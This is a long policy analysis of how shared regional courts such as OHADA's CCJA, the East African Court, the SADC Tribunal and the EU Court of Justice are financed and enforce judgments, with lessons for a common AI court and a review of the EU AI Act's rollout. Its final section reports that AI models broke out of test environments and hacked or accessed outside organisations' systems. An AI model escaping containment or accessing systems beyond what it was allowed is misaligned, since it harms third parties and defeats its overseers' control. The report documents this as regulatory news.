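In July OHADA's Council of Ministers endorsed the finance ministers' recommendations, including an "autonomous financing mechanism" that would make the organisation less dependent on annual payments. The Council also urged states to pay on time and adopted new rules on budgeting and accounting. Better accounts may persuade reluctant governments that OHADA spends their money carefully, but they don't force anyone to pay.

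These announcements give no figure for the arrears, so it is hard to tell how badly the arrears affect the court. They show that the problem persisted for more than two years after Mbaye's appeal. The CCJA's shortages of staff and premises are consistent with a lack of money, although slow recruitment can also leave a court short-staffed.

The CCJA earns some income of its own from registry fees and from fees charged by its arbitration centre. Ministers revised the registry fees in September 2025 so that the court could cover the cost of handling cases, according to OHADA's *Final Communiqué of the Fifty-Ninth Session of the Council of Ministers*. Eight arbitration cases that the centre started in 2024 were due to bring in about 168 million CFA francs (€257,000) if completed. The centre received sixteen new requests in the first nine months of that year, compared with thirteen in all of 2023.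 The court's president at the time wanted 100 a year in the medium term, about five times the 2024 rate.

Higher registry fees reduce the court's dependence on governments but make appeals more expensive. A bank with a claim for €2 million would barely notice an extra €500, but the bakery in Lomé with a €30,000 oven might decide not to appeal.

### The East African Community's arrears

Member states of the East African Community owed it $79.97 million in contributions on 18 May 2026, including $54.66 million from earlier years, according to the Burundi Times' *EAC's newest members at 0% payment as outstanding contributions hit $80 million* (2026). They had paid $30.69 million, or 55%, of the $56 million due for the financial year that was about to end.

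Kenya and Tanzania had paid in full, and Uganda had paid 97%. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, South Sudan and Somalia had paid nothing for that year. Together these three owed about $60 million, or three quarters of the total. All three joined after 2015, so admitting them had raised the Community's expected income much more than its actual income.

The East African Court of Justice shares the budget with the Community's secretariat, its assembly and several agencies, so the total doesn't show how much of the shortfall fell on the court. But the court is particularly vulnerable to shortfalls because most of its judges live in their home countries and travel to Arusha for sessions. Without money for flights and hotels, it has to postpone hearings.

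The Community's leaders agreed in March 2026 that, from July, states would share half the budget equally and the other half according to their economic strength and ability to pay. If the eight states had to contribute $56 million in total, for example, each would pay $3.5 million towards the half shared equally. A state with 2% of the Community's economic capacity would pay another $560,000, or about $4.1 million in total. If all $56 million were shared equally, it would pay $7 million.

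The new formula should help small, poor members, but it may not help the largest debtor, the Democratic Republic of the Congo. That country could owe more because its total output is among the larger in the Community, or less because its output per person is among the lowest. Even a lower bill might not lead a government that has paid nothing to start paying.

The leaders also agreed to a one-time cancellation of half the accumulated arrears. If this applied to the full $54.66 million, the Community would give up about $27 million that it might never have collected. Governments may delay their next payments because they expect another cancellation, and Kenya and Tanzania may question whether paying on time was worthwhile.

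### Trust funds and court fees

The Caribbean Court of Justice avoids annual bargaining over its budget. Before the court opened in 2005, the Caribbean Development Bank raised $100 million for a trust fund, and the member governments agreed to repay the bank. Independent trustees invest the money, and the returns pay for the court. The court keeps the money even if a government falls behind on its repayments to the bank.

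Jamaica and Trinidad and Tobago together took on more than half of the cost, although neither has ever used the court for final appeals. Their parliaments could easily have questioned an annual contribution every year, but the fund required one large commitment at the start, when the governments were still enthusiastic.

The weakness of a trust fund is that its investment returns have to keep up with the court's costs. If trustees can spend 4% a year without running the fund down, $100 million pays for a court that costs $4 million a year. If costs rose to $6 million, the fund would need $150 million. Governments would have to add money, or the trustees would have to spend some of the capital, leaving less for later years.

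The Unified Patent Court relies on fees, which its member states top up in the early years. Under its founding agreement, it is meant to become self-financing. When it opened, a patent owner suing for infringement paid a fixed fee of €11,000 plus up to €325,000 depending on the value of the case. A single suit at the highest rate therefore brought in more than the CCJA expected from its eight arbitrations. The patent court raised its fees by about a third in 2026.

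| Court | Main source of money | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| CCJA | Contributions from states, plus some fees | States pay late |
| East African Court | The Community's budget, with about 38% from donors | States pay late or donors withdraw |
| Caribbean Court | Returns on a trust fund | Costs rise faster than returns |
| Unified Patent Court | Fees, plus contributions from states in the early years | Cases decline or smaller companies stay away |

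Fees like the patent court's would be affordable for large AI developers but too high for a patient who wanted to sue over a chatbot's advice. A shared AI court that depended mainly on fees would also lose income whenever developers settled with regulators before a hearing, and it might have to dismiss technical staff it would need again for the next big case.

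## Enforcement: what happens after a judgment

Shared courts have no police or bailiffs, so they rely on national governments to carry out their judgments. A government may have no stake in the dispute, may own the losing company, or may have lost the case itself.

### From Abidjan to the bailiff

Suppose the CCJA orders the dealer in Dakar to repay the 20 million CFA francs that the bakery in Lomé paid for its faulty oven. The order has the same force in every member state as a local judgment. The dealer keeps its money in a Senegalese bank, so the bakery first seeks enforcement in Senegal.

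The bakery takes the judgment to an official whom the Senegalese government has chosen for this task. The official checks only that the document is genuine, then adds a standard passage ordering bailiffs and police to carry out the judgment. A bailiff can now freeze the dealer's bank account. If the dealer doesn't contest the seizure in time, the bank pays the bakery. OHADA's enforcement act governs the seizure, but Senegalese law decides which judge hears any objection. Only the CCJA can suspend enforcement of its own judgment.

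The official's check can take a few weeks, and in some countries there may have been no official to make it. Dickerson cites a 2008 article in which Félix Onana Etoundi wrote that many governments had never told the court whom they had chosen. Dieng (2009), in *L'exequatur des décisions et sentences CCJA*, also doubted that every state had done so, although Burkina Faso had named the chief registrar of its Court of Cassation in 2003. Until a government names someone, a company can hold a final judgment that no bailiff in that country has to enforce.

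Debtors can escape enforcement by hiding their assets or alleging that the other side won by fraud. If their wealth is in land, they can object that the land is unregistered, because the enforcement act requires registration before a forced sale. *L'exécution de jugements civils et sentences arbitrales en RDC* (2016) also lists interference by politicians and the theft of money meant for enforcement as obstacles in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

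Mistakes in a bailiff's paperwork used to help debtors too, since they could invalidate a seizure even if they harmed nobody. The revised enforcement act of October 2023 requires the debtor to show harm. The CCJA applied this rule on 22 May 2025, in a case discussed in Droits africains des affaires' *Effet du sursis à exécution sur une saisie antérieure à son prononcé* (2025). The CCJA also held that a court order suspending a judgment did not undo seizures the creditor had already made. Alexis Ndzuenkeu, the magistrate who wrote the commentary, objects that this makes the suspension almost pointless. He prefers the French solution, in which the seizure stands but the bank doesn't pay until the dispute over the judgment ends.

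If the police refuse to help a bailiff, the state is liable under the original act. But the CCJA held in 2008 that this rule gives creditors no special right to bring their claims directly to it. A creditor would normally have to sue the state in that state's own courts first.

### How often losers pay

When Dickerson wrote, the CCJA collected no data on whether its judgments were carried out, so she based her view that losers usually comply mainly on companies' willingness to keep paying for appeals. The court's president and chief registrar also told her they had received no appeals complaining that a judgment had not been carried out.

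Her inference is weaker than it looks for large claims. For a creditor, an appeal is worth its cost if

chance of winning × chance of collecting × sum at stake > cost of the appeal

If a bank has an even chance of winning €2 million and an appeal costs €20,000, appealing is worthwhile when the bank has more than a 2% chance of collecting after a win. A bakery that must spend €5,000 to appeal, with an even chance of winning €30,000, needs more than a 33% chance of collecting. Appeals over small sums are therefore much better evidence that judgments are paid than large appeals by banks, and a count of all appeals mixes the two.

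Many appellants are also debtors trying to overturn a national judgment. They have little reason to appeal unless they fear that a bailiff will enforce it, so their appeals suggest that national enforcement has some effect. According to Droits africains des affaires' *Présentation générale du nouvel AUPSRVE* (2024), the 1998 enforcement act generated nearly half of the cases before the CCJA. That act also covered simplified procedures for debt recovery, so not all of these cases concerned seizures. Still, creditors evidently seize property fairly often, and debtors contest the seizures.

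The lack of complaints to the CCJA is weak evidence that losing parties pay, because a creditor with an unpaid judgment normally goes to a bailiff or a national judge. Dickerson proposed that the court ask winning parties to report back within a year, which would take little work with a few hundred cases a year. Private parties that lose probably pay often enough to make the court worth using, but the evidence here doesn't show whether the payment rate is closer to 40% or 90%.

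### A national judgment in another member state

Suppose the bakery had won in Togo's court of appeal and the dealer had not appealed to Abidjan. Senegal would treat the Togolese judgment as foreign, even though both countries apply the same Uniform Acts. The bakery would need a Senegalese court to issue an *exequatur*, an order that makes a foreign judgment enforceable there.

*Legal Integration and Circulation of Courts Decisions in the OHADA Area* (Gbaguidi, 2018) compares national laws and finds that the conditions for this order vary. Some states list four conditions, others list five or six, and some require the order without listing any. A judge may have to check that the first court had jurisdiction, that it chose the right country's law and that its judgment is final. Most OHADA states have signed a 1961 convention with common conditions, which reduces the differences.

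Gbaguidi thinks OHADA's drafters left this gap on purpose, since they closed it for a few subjects. Judgments on road transport, for example, become enforceable in other member states after simple formalities. He regards the general requirement as an obstacle to integration but would keep it for now because he doesn't fully trust the courts of every member state. The EU abolished the equivalent step for most civil and commercial judgments in January 2015.

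A shared AI statute would not by itself make one country's decisions enforceable in the others. If a regulator in Lomé fined a developer whose only money was in Dakar, it could have even more trouble collecting than the bakery, since courts generally refuse to collect another state's public penalties. The treaty would have to require member states to enforce each other's fines.

### When the state owns the debtor

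Former employees of Togo Télécom won a claim against the company, which didn't pay. They had its bank accounts frozen, but Togolese courts released the money, holding that OHADA's enforcement act protected the company from seizure. The sum at stake was about 119 million CFA francs, then nearly $250,000.

The employees had a strong argument from national law, because a Togolese statute of 1990 subjected public enterprises to private law and so let creditors treat them much like any other company. *La jurisprudence de la Cour commune de justice et d'arbitrage (CCJA)* (Masuku Ayikaba, 2022) recounts that the CCJA nevertheless ruled against the employees in July 2005. The court read Article 30 of the enforcement act as giving public enterprises immunity and held that this displaced the Togolese statute, so the act's primacy over national law gave the company more protection than its own government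 had chosen to give it.

Dieng considers the ruling correct on the text but thinks the drafters confused public enterprises, which sell goods and services, with public establishments, which are closer to government agencies. Dickerson suspects that the judges were also cautious because they may have feared that a state would refuse to enforce a judgment against its own company. The CCJA ruled the same way in *Arrêt n° 024/2014* (2014), which protected the port of Lomé from nineteen claimants.

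According to Minime, one of its judges, in *Exécution forcée sur les biens des entités publiques*, the CCJA began to reverse itself in April 2018, when it allowed a creditor to seize the bank accounts of a Congolese hotel company whose shares were split equally between private investors and public bodies. In March 2022 it went further and refused immunity to SNEL, the Congolese national electricity company, because SNEL had the legal form of an ordinary company, even though the state was its only shareholder. The court had given a practical reason for a strict approach in a 2020 ruling, which was that any company could otherwise bring in the state as a shareholder and then surprise its creditors by claiming immunity.

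OHADA's ministers wrote the stricter approach into the revised enforcement act, which took effect on 16 February 2024. The new Article 30 protects the state, local authorities and public establishments unless they expressly waive their immunity. It no longer mentions public enterprises, so creditors can in principle seize these enterprises' property.

Another article allows each state to declare particular assets exempt from seizure. The Democratic Republic of the Congo used it on 21 August 2024, six months after the reform took effect, when it issued a decree exempting the assets of public enterprises, establishments and services. Bailiffs who ignore the decree risk prosecution or disciplinary action. A month before the decree, the government had acted against what it regarded as abusive seizures of public companies' bank deposits, as the Congolese journalist Bayombo reported.

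Yemba Olela, in *Le Décret n°24/04 du 21 Août 2024 portant sauvetage du patrimoine*, argues that the decree does not cover state-owned companies that have an ordinary commercial form and compete in the market. On that reading, SNEL's creditors could still seize its accounts. He also warns that no serious investor would want to contract with a body whose assets nobody can seize. Unlike Article 30, the decree doesn't let the body waive its protection. If the
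decree is held to cover these companies too, a national measure will have taken back much of what the common reform gave creditors.

Creditors of the state itself have few options. They can set the debt off against money they owe the state, such as taxes, if both debts are certain and due. In Cameroon they can also ask a committee at the finance ministry to have the debt entered in the public debtor's budget, a procedure that OHADA presented at a workshop in June 2026. *Le recouvrement forcé des dettes des personnes morales de droit public* (Akamesse, 2026) concludes that forced recovery from public bodies in Cameroon remains limited even after the reform.

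### How the EU makes governments comply

A government that breaks a treaty cannot be expected to enforce it against itself, so the EU relies on the European Commission, which can open an infringement proceeding against a member state. The Commission sends the government a letter setting out the suspected breach, then a formal opinion with a deadline. If the government still doesn't comply, the Commission can take it to the EU Court of Justice.

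A first judgment normally only declares the breach. If the state ignores it, the Commission can return to the court and ask for a lump sum, a penalty for each further day of delay, or both. (For a failure to report national measures carrying out a directive, the court can impose a fine the first time.) The Commission calculates the daily penalty by multiplying a basic rate, about €3,000 since 2023, by factors for seriousness, duration and the state's ability to pay. With a seriousness factor of 10, a duration factor of 2 and an ability factor of 0.5, it would ask for

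€3,000 × 10 × 2 × 0.5 = €30,000 a day

The judges can choose a different amount. The procedure is slow. The court ruled in April 1992 that Greece had failed to deal with a toxic waste dump in Crete, but did not fine Greece until July 2000. The fine of €20,000 a day was the EU's first of this kind.

The Commission says that states comply in more than 90% of infringement cases before it refers them to the court. That figure includes many minor breaches and late notifications, so it is weak evidence of compliance in the disputes that governments care about most.

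Urgent orders are a better guide to those disputes. In July 2017 the court told Poland to stop logging in the Białowieża Forest while it considered the case. Poland largely stopped only in November, after the court threatened a penalty of at least €100,000 a day. In May 2021 the court ordered Poland to stop mining coal at Turów, near the Czech border. The mine belonged to a state-controlled energy company and supplied a large power station, and Poland kept it open even after the court imposed a penalty of €500,000 a day in September. When Poland settled with the Czech government in February 2022, it owed €68.5 million for 137 days of penalties.

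Poland refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Poland. It has done the same to Hungary, which in June 2024 was fined €200 million plus €1 million a day for ignoring an earlier ruling on asylum. Deductions collect the fines, but they don't ensure that a state reopens an asylum office or closes a mine. They work only because the EU pays its members large sums. OHADA has no comparable payments to withhold and struggles to collect its members' contributions.

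### Compliance with the ECOWAS and East African courts

Officials of the ECOWAS Court have put compliance with its judgments at roughly 30%. This is the best overall figure available, but it is unclear how the court classifies a government that pays compensation but doesn't change the offending law, or one that still has time to comply. The figure also can't be compared directly with the Commission's 90%, which counts settlements before a case reaches court.

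The ECOWAS Court's rulings are binding, and each member state is supposed to name an authority to carry them out. For years most members did not name one, much like the OHADA states that Onana Etoundi criticised. Abou Koini (2024), in *L'influence des décisions de la Cour de justice de la CEDEAO*, describes permanent tension between the court and national courts, which leaves its rulings with little influence on national judges.

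One-time payments seem to be among the easier orders to obey. In 2008 the court held Niger responsible for failing to protect Hadijatou Mani, who was sold into slavery at twelve, and awarded her 10 million CFA francs. Niger paid within months. That same year the court ordered the Gambia to release a journalist, Ebrima Manneh, and pay him $100,000. Yahya Jammeh's government denied holding him and ignored the ruling. Manneh never reappeared, and his family received money only after Jammeh lost power.

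The East African Court has no equally simple compliance rate, and the evidence from individual cases is mixed. In 2014 it barred Tanzania from building a paved road across the northern Serengeti, and Tanzania has not built one. But foreign donors and conservation groups also opposed the road, so the ruling may not have been decisive. In 2019 the court told Tanzania to bring its media law into line with the Community treaty. Parliament amended parts of the law only in 2023, under a new president who was already loosening restrictions on the press.

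### Attacks on the courts themselves

A government can also respond to a ruling by trying to weaken the court. The Southern African Development Community (SADC), a regional bloc that includes South Africa and Zimbabwe, had a tribunal that could hear cases from individuals. In November 2008 it ruled for Mike Campbell and dozens of other farmers, most of them white, whose land Zimbabwe had seized without compensation. The tribunal found that Zimbabwe had discriminated by race and denied the farmers access to a court. It ordered the government to let farmers who were still on their land stay there and to compensate those it had already evicted.

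Zimbabwe refused, and began to argue that the tribunal had never had a valid legal basis. The tribunal reported the refusal to SADC's heads of government, who had the power to act against Zimbabwe. In August 2010 they instead ordered a review of the tribunal and suspended it in practice by declining to renew or replace judges whose terms were ending. The reviewer concluded that the tribunal was lawful, but the leaders kept it closed, and in 2014 they adopted a new protocol under which only states could bring cases.

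The farmers did recover something through South African courts, which registered the tribunal's order that Zimbabwe pay legal costs. In 2015 a house in Cape Town belonging to Zimbabwe's government was sold at auction. It had no immunity because the government had been renting it out, which was a commercial use. South Africa's Constitutional Court later held that the country's president had acted unlawfully in helping to close the tribunal, but the ruling did not reopen it.

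Alter, Gathii and Helfer (2016), in *Backlash against International Courts in West, East and Southern Africa*, compare this episode with two earlier attacks.

| Court | Ruling | Government's aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOWAS Court | Ordered the Gambia to release Manneh, 2008 | Restrict human-rights cases | Other members rejected the proposal |
| East African Court | Blocked Kenya's choice of members for the regional assembly, 2006 | Abolish the court or remove judges | Court survived, with a two-month limit for bringing cases and wider grounds for removing judges |
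| SADC Tribunal | Ruled for farmers against Zimbabwe, 2008 | Disable the tribunal | Suspended, then stripped of individual cases |

They attribute the different results mainly to who defended each court. In West Africa, the ECOWAS Commission sent the Gambia's proposal to legal experts and then to justice ministers, which gave human-rights groups time to organise against it. In East Africa, governments agreed the treaty changes within weeks, but lawyers' associations and members of the regional assembly resisted, and Kenya got less than it wanted. SADC's secretariat did little to protect the tribunal, the bloc had no parliament with formal powers, and civil society groups mobilised too late.

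With only three cases, it is hard to separate the effect of procedure from the effect of what the courts ruled. Zimbabwe's land seizures divided the region far more than the detention of one journalist did, and Robert Mugabe had a standing among southern African leaders that Jammeh lacked in West Africa. Still, procedure plausibly mattered, and a treaty can shape it by requiring notice, consultation and an expert opinion before members change a court's powers.

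If individuals' access to a court is optional for each state, a government can withdraw it without its neighbours' support. Individuals can sue a state directly at the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights only if that state has filed a declaration allowing it. Rwanda, Tanzania, Benin and Côte d'Ivoire withdrew their declarations between 2016 and 2020. The African Court (2025) counted 34 parties to its protocol, only eight of which had a declaration in place.

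### Orders to stop an AI system

A bailiff can freeze a developer's bank account but cannot easily tell whether the developer has shut down a model, because the developer could run a copy on servers abroad or offer the same system under a new name. A court ordering a shutdown would therefore need technical inspectors to check compliance, and a daily penalty that bailiffs could collect. Bailiffs could not collect the penalty if the developer had no assets in any member state.

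Turów suggests that financial penalties may not make a government act against a favoured national company. Poland understood the order, and the EU could collect the penalty effectively, but the government preferred to lose the money. It might make the same choice to protect a national AI champion, especially if hospitals or banks already depended on the company's systems. If the state owned the company, a decree like the Congolese one could also shield its assets from creditors and perhaps regulators. A common AI statute could prevent that by stating that no national exemption applies to its penalties.

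An order against a government's own use of AI would be the hardest to enforce. Outsiders may not know whether a police force has switched off a system that ranks suspects, whereas anyone can see whether Tanzania has built a road. The property of the agency that runs the system is immune from seizure, and the agency may keep its records secret. Outside the EU, a shared court would mostly depend on national judges, parliaments and journalists to discover a breach and press the government to end it.

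Judges who know this may avoid such orders, as Dickerson suspects they did for Togo Télécom. The AI rules would then be weak where governments use the technology themselves. But a new court that began by ruling against the police or the army could lose its powers before it had many defenders. The SADC Tribunal had been hearing cases for only about three years when the region's leaders suspended it.

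## The EU AI Act: one AI law in twenty-seven states

The EU's AI Act is the closest existing test of a common AI law with a shared court. It is uniform law because it is an EU regulation, even though its official title uses only the term "harmonised rules". The EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg has the final say on what it means.

The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages until August 2028. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, days before most of them were due to start. There is now some evidence about adoption and capacity, but only four months of evidence about enforcement against the developers of the largest models.

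### Prohibited uses, high-risk systems and general-purpose models

The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public guide to the law, lists nine prohibited practices. They include social scoring, scraping the internet to build facial-recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The ninth, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Some lawyers count these as two prohibitions.

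High-risk systems are legal but heavily regulated. They include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and AI used as a safety component in a product such as a surgical robot. The developer must manage risks, check the quality of the training data, keep technical records, let a human oversee the system and make it suitably accurate and secure.

Transparency duties are lighter. A chatbot has to make clear that it is a machine, and companies must label deepfakes.

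General-purpose AI models, such as large language models, have their own chapter. Every developer of one must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy on copyright. If a model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would be just over the threshold:

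6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 1.02 × 10^25

| Rules | Example | Usual enforcer | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Social scoring | National authority | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| High-risk systems | Software that ranks job applicants | National authority | €15 million or 3% |
| Transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes | National authority | €15 million or 3% |
| General-purpose models | Large language models | European Commission | €15 million or 3% |

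The maximum fine is normally 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A model developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. For one with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is only €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million.

The fines are less uniform than they appear in the table, because each state decides whether and how much public bodies can be fined. A town council that used a banned system could face a large fine in one country and none in another. The Act also excludes AI that states use only for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion avoids conflicts with armies and intelligence services that might lead a government to leave a stricter regime, but it also means the Act doesn't cover some of the most dangerous uses of AI.

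### Who enforces the Act

National market-surveillance authorities carry out most compliance investigations, according to the law firm Orrick (2024). In many fields, these authorities already check that products on sale are safe. They can demand documents and order an AI system off the market. Each state also needs a notifying authority to designate and supervise the private bodies that certify some high-risk systems.

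The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through the AI Office, which is part of the Commission rather than an independent agency. Since the 2026 amendment, the Office has also supervised most systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot from the developer of the underlying language model. National authorities supervise the exceptions listed in the amendment, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

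This division gives the shared court two kinds of case. If Portugal's authority orders a hiring tool off the market, the developer can challenge the order in a Portuguese court, which may refer a question to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. If the Commission fines a model developer, the company can sue directly in the EU's General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The direct route avoids twenty-seven sets of national judges but can be very slow. In a competition case that followed the same route, the Commission fined Google in June 2017 and the Court of Justice gave its final ruling in September 2024.

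In November 2024 a court in Sofia referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice in a dispute between the mobile operator Yettel Bulgaria and a customer about automatically calculated charges. One question concerned the Act's right to an explanation of certain AI decisions, which did not apply until August 2026 and covers only high-risk systems. A phone bill dispute is an unusual test of that right, but the reference shows that a trial court in one state can put a question about AI law to the shared court within months of the law entering into force. Courts in OHADA's system have no strong habit of making such references.

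### How a high-risk system reaches the market

Suppose a company in Lisbon develops three high-risk products. The first ranks job applicants, the second uses cameras to estimate shoppers' emotions, and the third guides a surgical robot. Before selling any of them, the company will have to complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements.

The developer of a hiring tool may assess the tool without an outside body. It checks its own quality-management system, compares the tool's technical documentation with each requirement, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match the documentation. It then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and enters the tool in an EU database. Developers of most other stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for exams and credit, follow the same steps. The procedure isn't an AI safety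 audit, because no outsider has to examine these systems before they go on sale. An authority can inspect the records later.

Stricter rules apply to the emotion-reading system because it is biometric. (Using it on the shop's own employees would be illegal in most circumstances.) The company may assess this system itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards that cover the Act's requirements. Otherwise it has to hire a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess conformity. The body reviews the quality-management system and the documentation, can ask for the training and test data, and can run its own tests. Its certificate lasts at most four years, and a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

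A notified body must already assess the surgical robot under the EU's medical-device law. The same body will check the AI requirements in the same procedure, if it has the expertise.

Every member state must accept a notified body's certificate, whichever state designated the body. The Act therefore relies on mutual recognition even though it is a uniform law. A careless notifying authority in one country could let weak notified bodies serve developers from all the others, and developers choose and pay the body that certifies them.

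### Harmonised standards

The Act sets broad requirements, such as "an appropriate level of accuracy", and harmonised standards are meant to specify what engineers should measure to meet them. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has listed a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. An authority can still argue that the product breaks the law, but it has to overcome that presumption.

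In May 2023, the Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out that month, while the others were still in development.

Quality management is one of the less technical subjects. The new standard covers how to organise the Lisbon company's testing but probably not how accurately a camera must recognise an emotion, so the company would still need a notified body for its second product.

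For general-purpose models, the Commission had not requested standards by October 2026. Instead, it points developers to a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed and Meta refused to sign in 2025. The Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to a standard, but following it doesn't give a company the legal presumption of compliance.

### The postponement of July 2026

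On 19 November 2025, after what Slaughter and May's *AI Act changes* describes as intense lobbying, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. The new dates would depend on when standards and other support became available, up to a final deadline. Parliament preferred fixed dates and adopted its position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*.

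Parliament and the Council had expected to agree in late April, but a dispute over AI inside regulated products delayed them, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June. The resulting regulation, (EU) 2026/1744, is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). It took effect on 27 July, six days before most high-risk duties would have begun.

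| Starting date | Rules | Earlier date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First eight prohibitions | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; deadline for states to name authorities | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties; Commission's powers over general-purpose models | Unchanged |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on generating non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material | None (new) |
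| 2 December 2026 | Marking of synthetic content by generators already on sale before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 |

The delay is therefore sixteen months for the hiring tool and twelve for the surgical robot. The official reasons were that the standards were missing and countries had been slow to set up national authorities. Without the delay, a company would have had to prove compliance without agreed tests and, in some countries, without an authority to answer its questions.

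The amendment also left AI in machines mainly to the EU's machinery regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the legislators feared overlaps between that regulation and the AI Act. The change is convenient for manufacturers of industrial robots, but every such exception spreads the AI rules across more laws.

Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks, whose credit-scoring systems count as high-risk, were relieved by the delay. Other critics of regulation wanted much more. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act over-regulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo considers the changes mostly cosmetic and thinks they have only given the EU more time.

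In November 2025, shortly before the Commission published its proposals, 127 civil-society organisations called the wider package of digital reforms the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. Their case is easy to see in hiring. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects an applicant in 2027, its developer will not yet have had to test it under the Act or keep the required records. Other laws, such as those on discrimination and personal data, will still apply, but the applicant may struggle to prove a claim without those records.

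The delay will also have effects after it ends, because the Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless the developer later makes a significant change to the design. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could escape the rules for as long as its design stays much the same. Developers update AI products often, so many products will lose the exemption, but it gives developers a reason to describe large changes as small ones.

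Raposo's complaint about time seems stronger than the claim that the changes were cosmetic, because a sixteen-month delay matters to both companies and job applicants. But the delay is useful only if the standards arrive. When the first standard appeared, the standards bodies had already missed two deadlines and had about fourteen months left. If they also miss December 2027, the EU will have to either enforce the rules without agreed tests or postpone them again. Companies that expect a second postponement have less reason to prepare.

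The EU showed that it can amend a uniform AI text quickly. The change took a little over eight months from proposal to effect and applied in every state on the same day, whereas OHADA's statutes have typically gone about seventeen years before a major revision. Unfortunately, the change postponed duties that the EU was not ready to enforce.

### Late authorities and small teams

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities under the Act, and many missed the deadline. Some OHADA states, which have far smaller budgets, similarly never told the court in Abidjan which official would check its judgments.

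Denmark acted early on the prohibited uses, passing a law in May 2025 that named the authorities responsible for them. Yet on 6 August 2026 B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that the country still had no national supervisor and that Danes had no way to complain. The 2025 law probably didn't cover the transparency duties that had begun on 2 August 2026. A Dane who suspected that a company's "customer adviser" was a chatbot had no office to complain to, despite having a right under EU law.

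The Commission can bring infringement proceedings against a state that fails to name an authority, but these are slow, and the Act does not let the Commission do the missing authority's work in the meantime. A testing firm must apply for notified-body status in the state where it is established, so it cannot become a notified body for AI until that state has a working notifying authority.

The EU met this bottleneck before, when it tightened its rules on medical devices. Manufacturers waited so long for notified bodies to assess their devices that in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines by several years. AI certifiers will need people who understand machine learning as well as the law, and AI developers can usually pay such people more.

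The Act requires each national authority to have enough permanent staff with knowledge of AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and safety. This costs small states much more per resident. Suppose it takes a team of at least ten people to cover these subjects. Germany has roughly 150 times as many inhabitants as Malta, so the same team would cost each Maltese resident about 150 times as much. Germany would need a larger team because it has more companies to supervise, but it would not need 1,500 people. States can share the work by accepting each other's certificates and coordinating investigations, but every state must still have its own authority.

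Putting general-purpose models under one office avoids this problem. A small state doesn't need specialists who can test the largest language models, because the AI Office does it for everyone. But the Office is small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible for evaluating these models had 36 people. The Office as a whole had more than 125 in 2025, but some work on research funding and industrial policy. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, thinks the Office has enough legal power but needs more money, expertise and political backing.

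### What the AI Office has done with its powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and fine the companies. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then, and that in its requests the Office assumed companies had used the preparatory period well. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

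*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than thirty companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received these requests. The evaluation unit therefore has roughly one person for each company. The questions covered security, outside testing, monitoring after release and copyright.

Two accidents made the requests more urgent. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The same month, Anthropic said that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests meant to keep them away from real systems.

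On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the developers should get their models under control and mentioned a possible recall, though none followed. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised its strongest power in public over specific incidents.

In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

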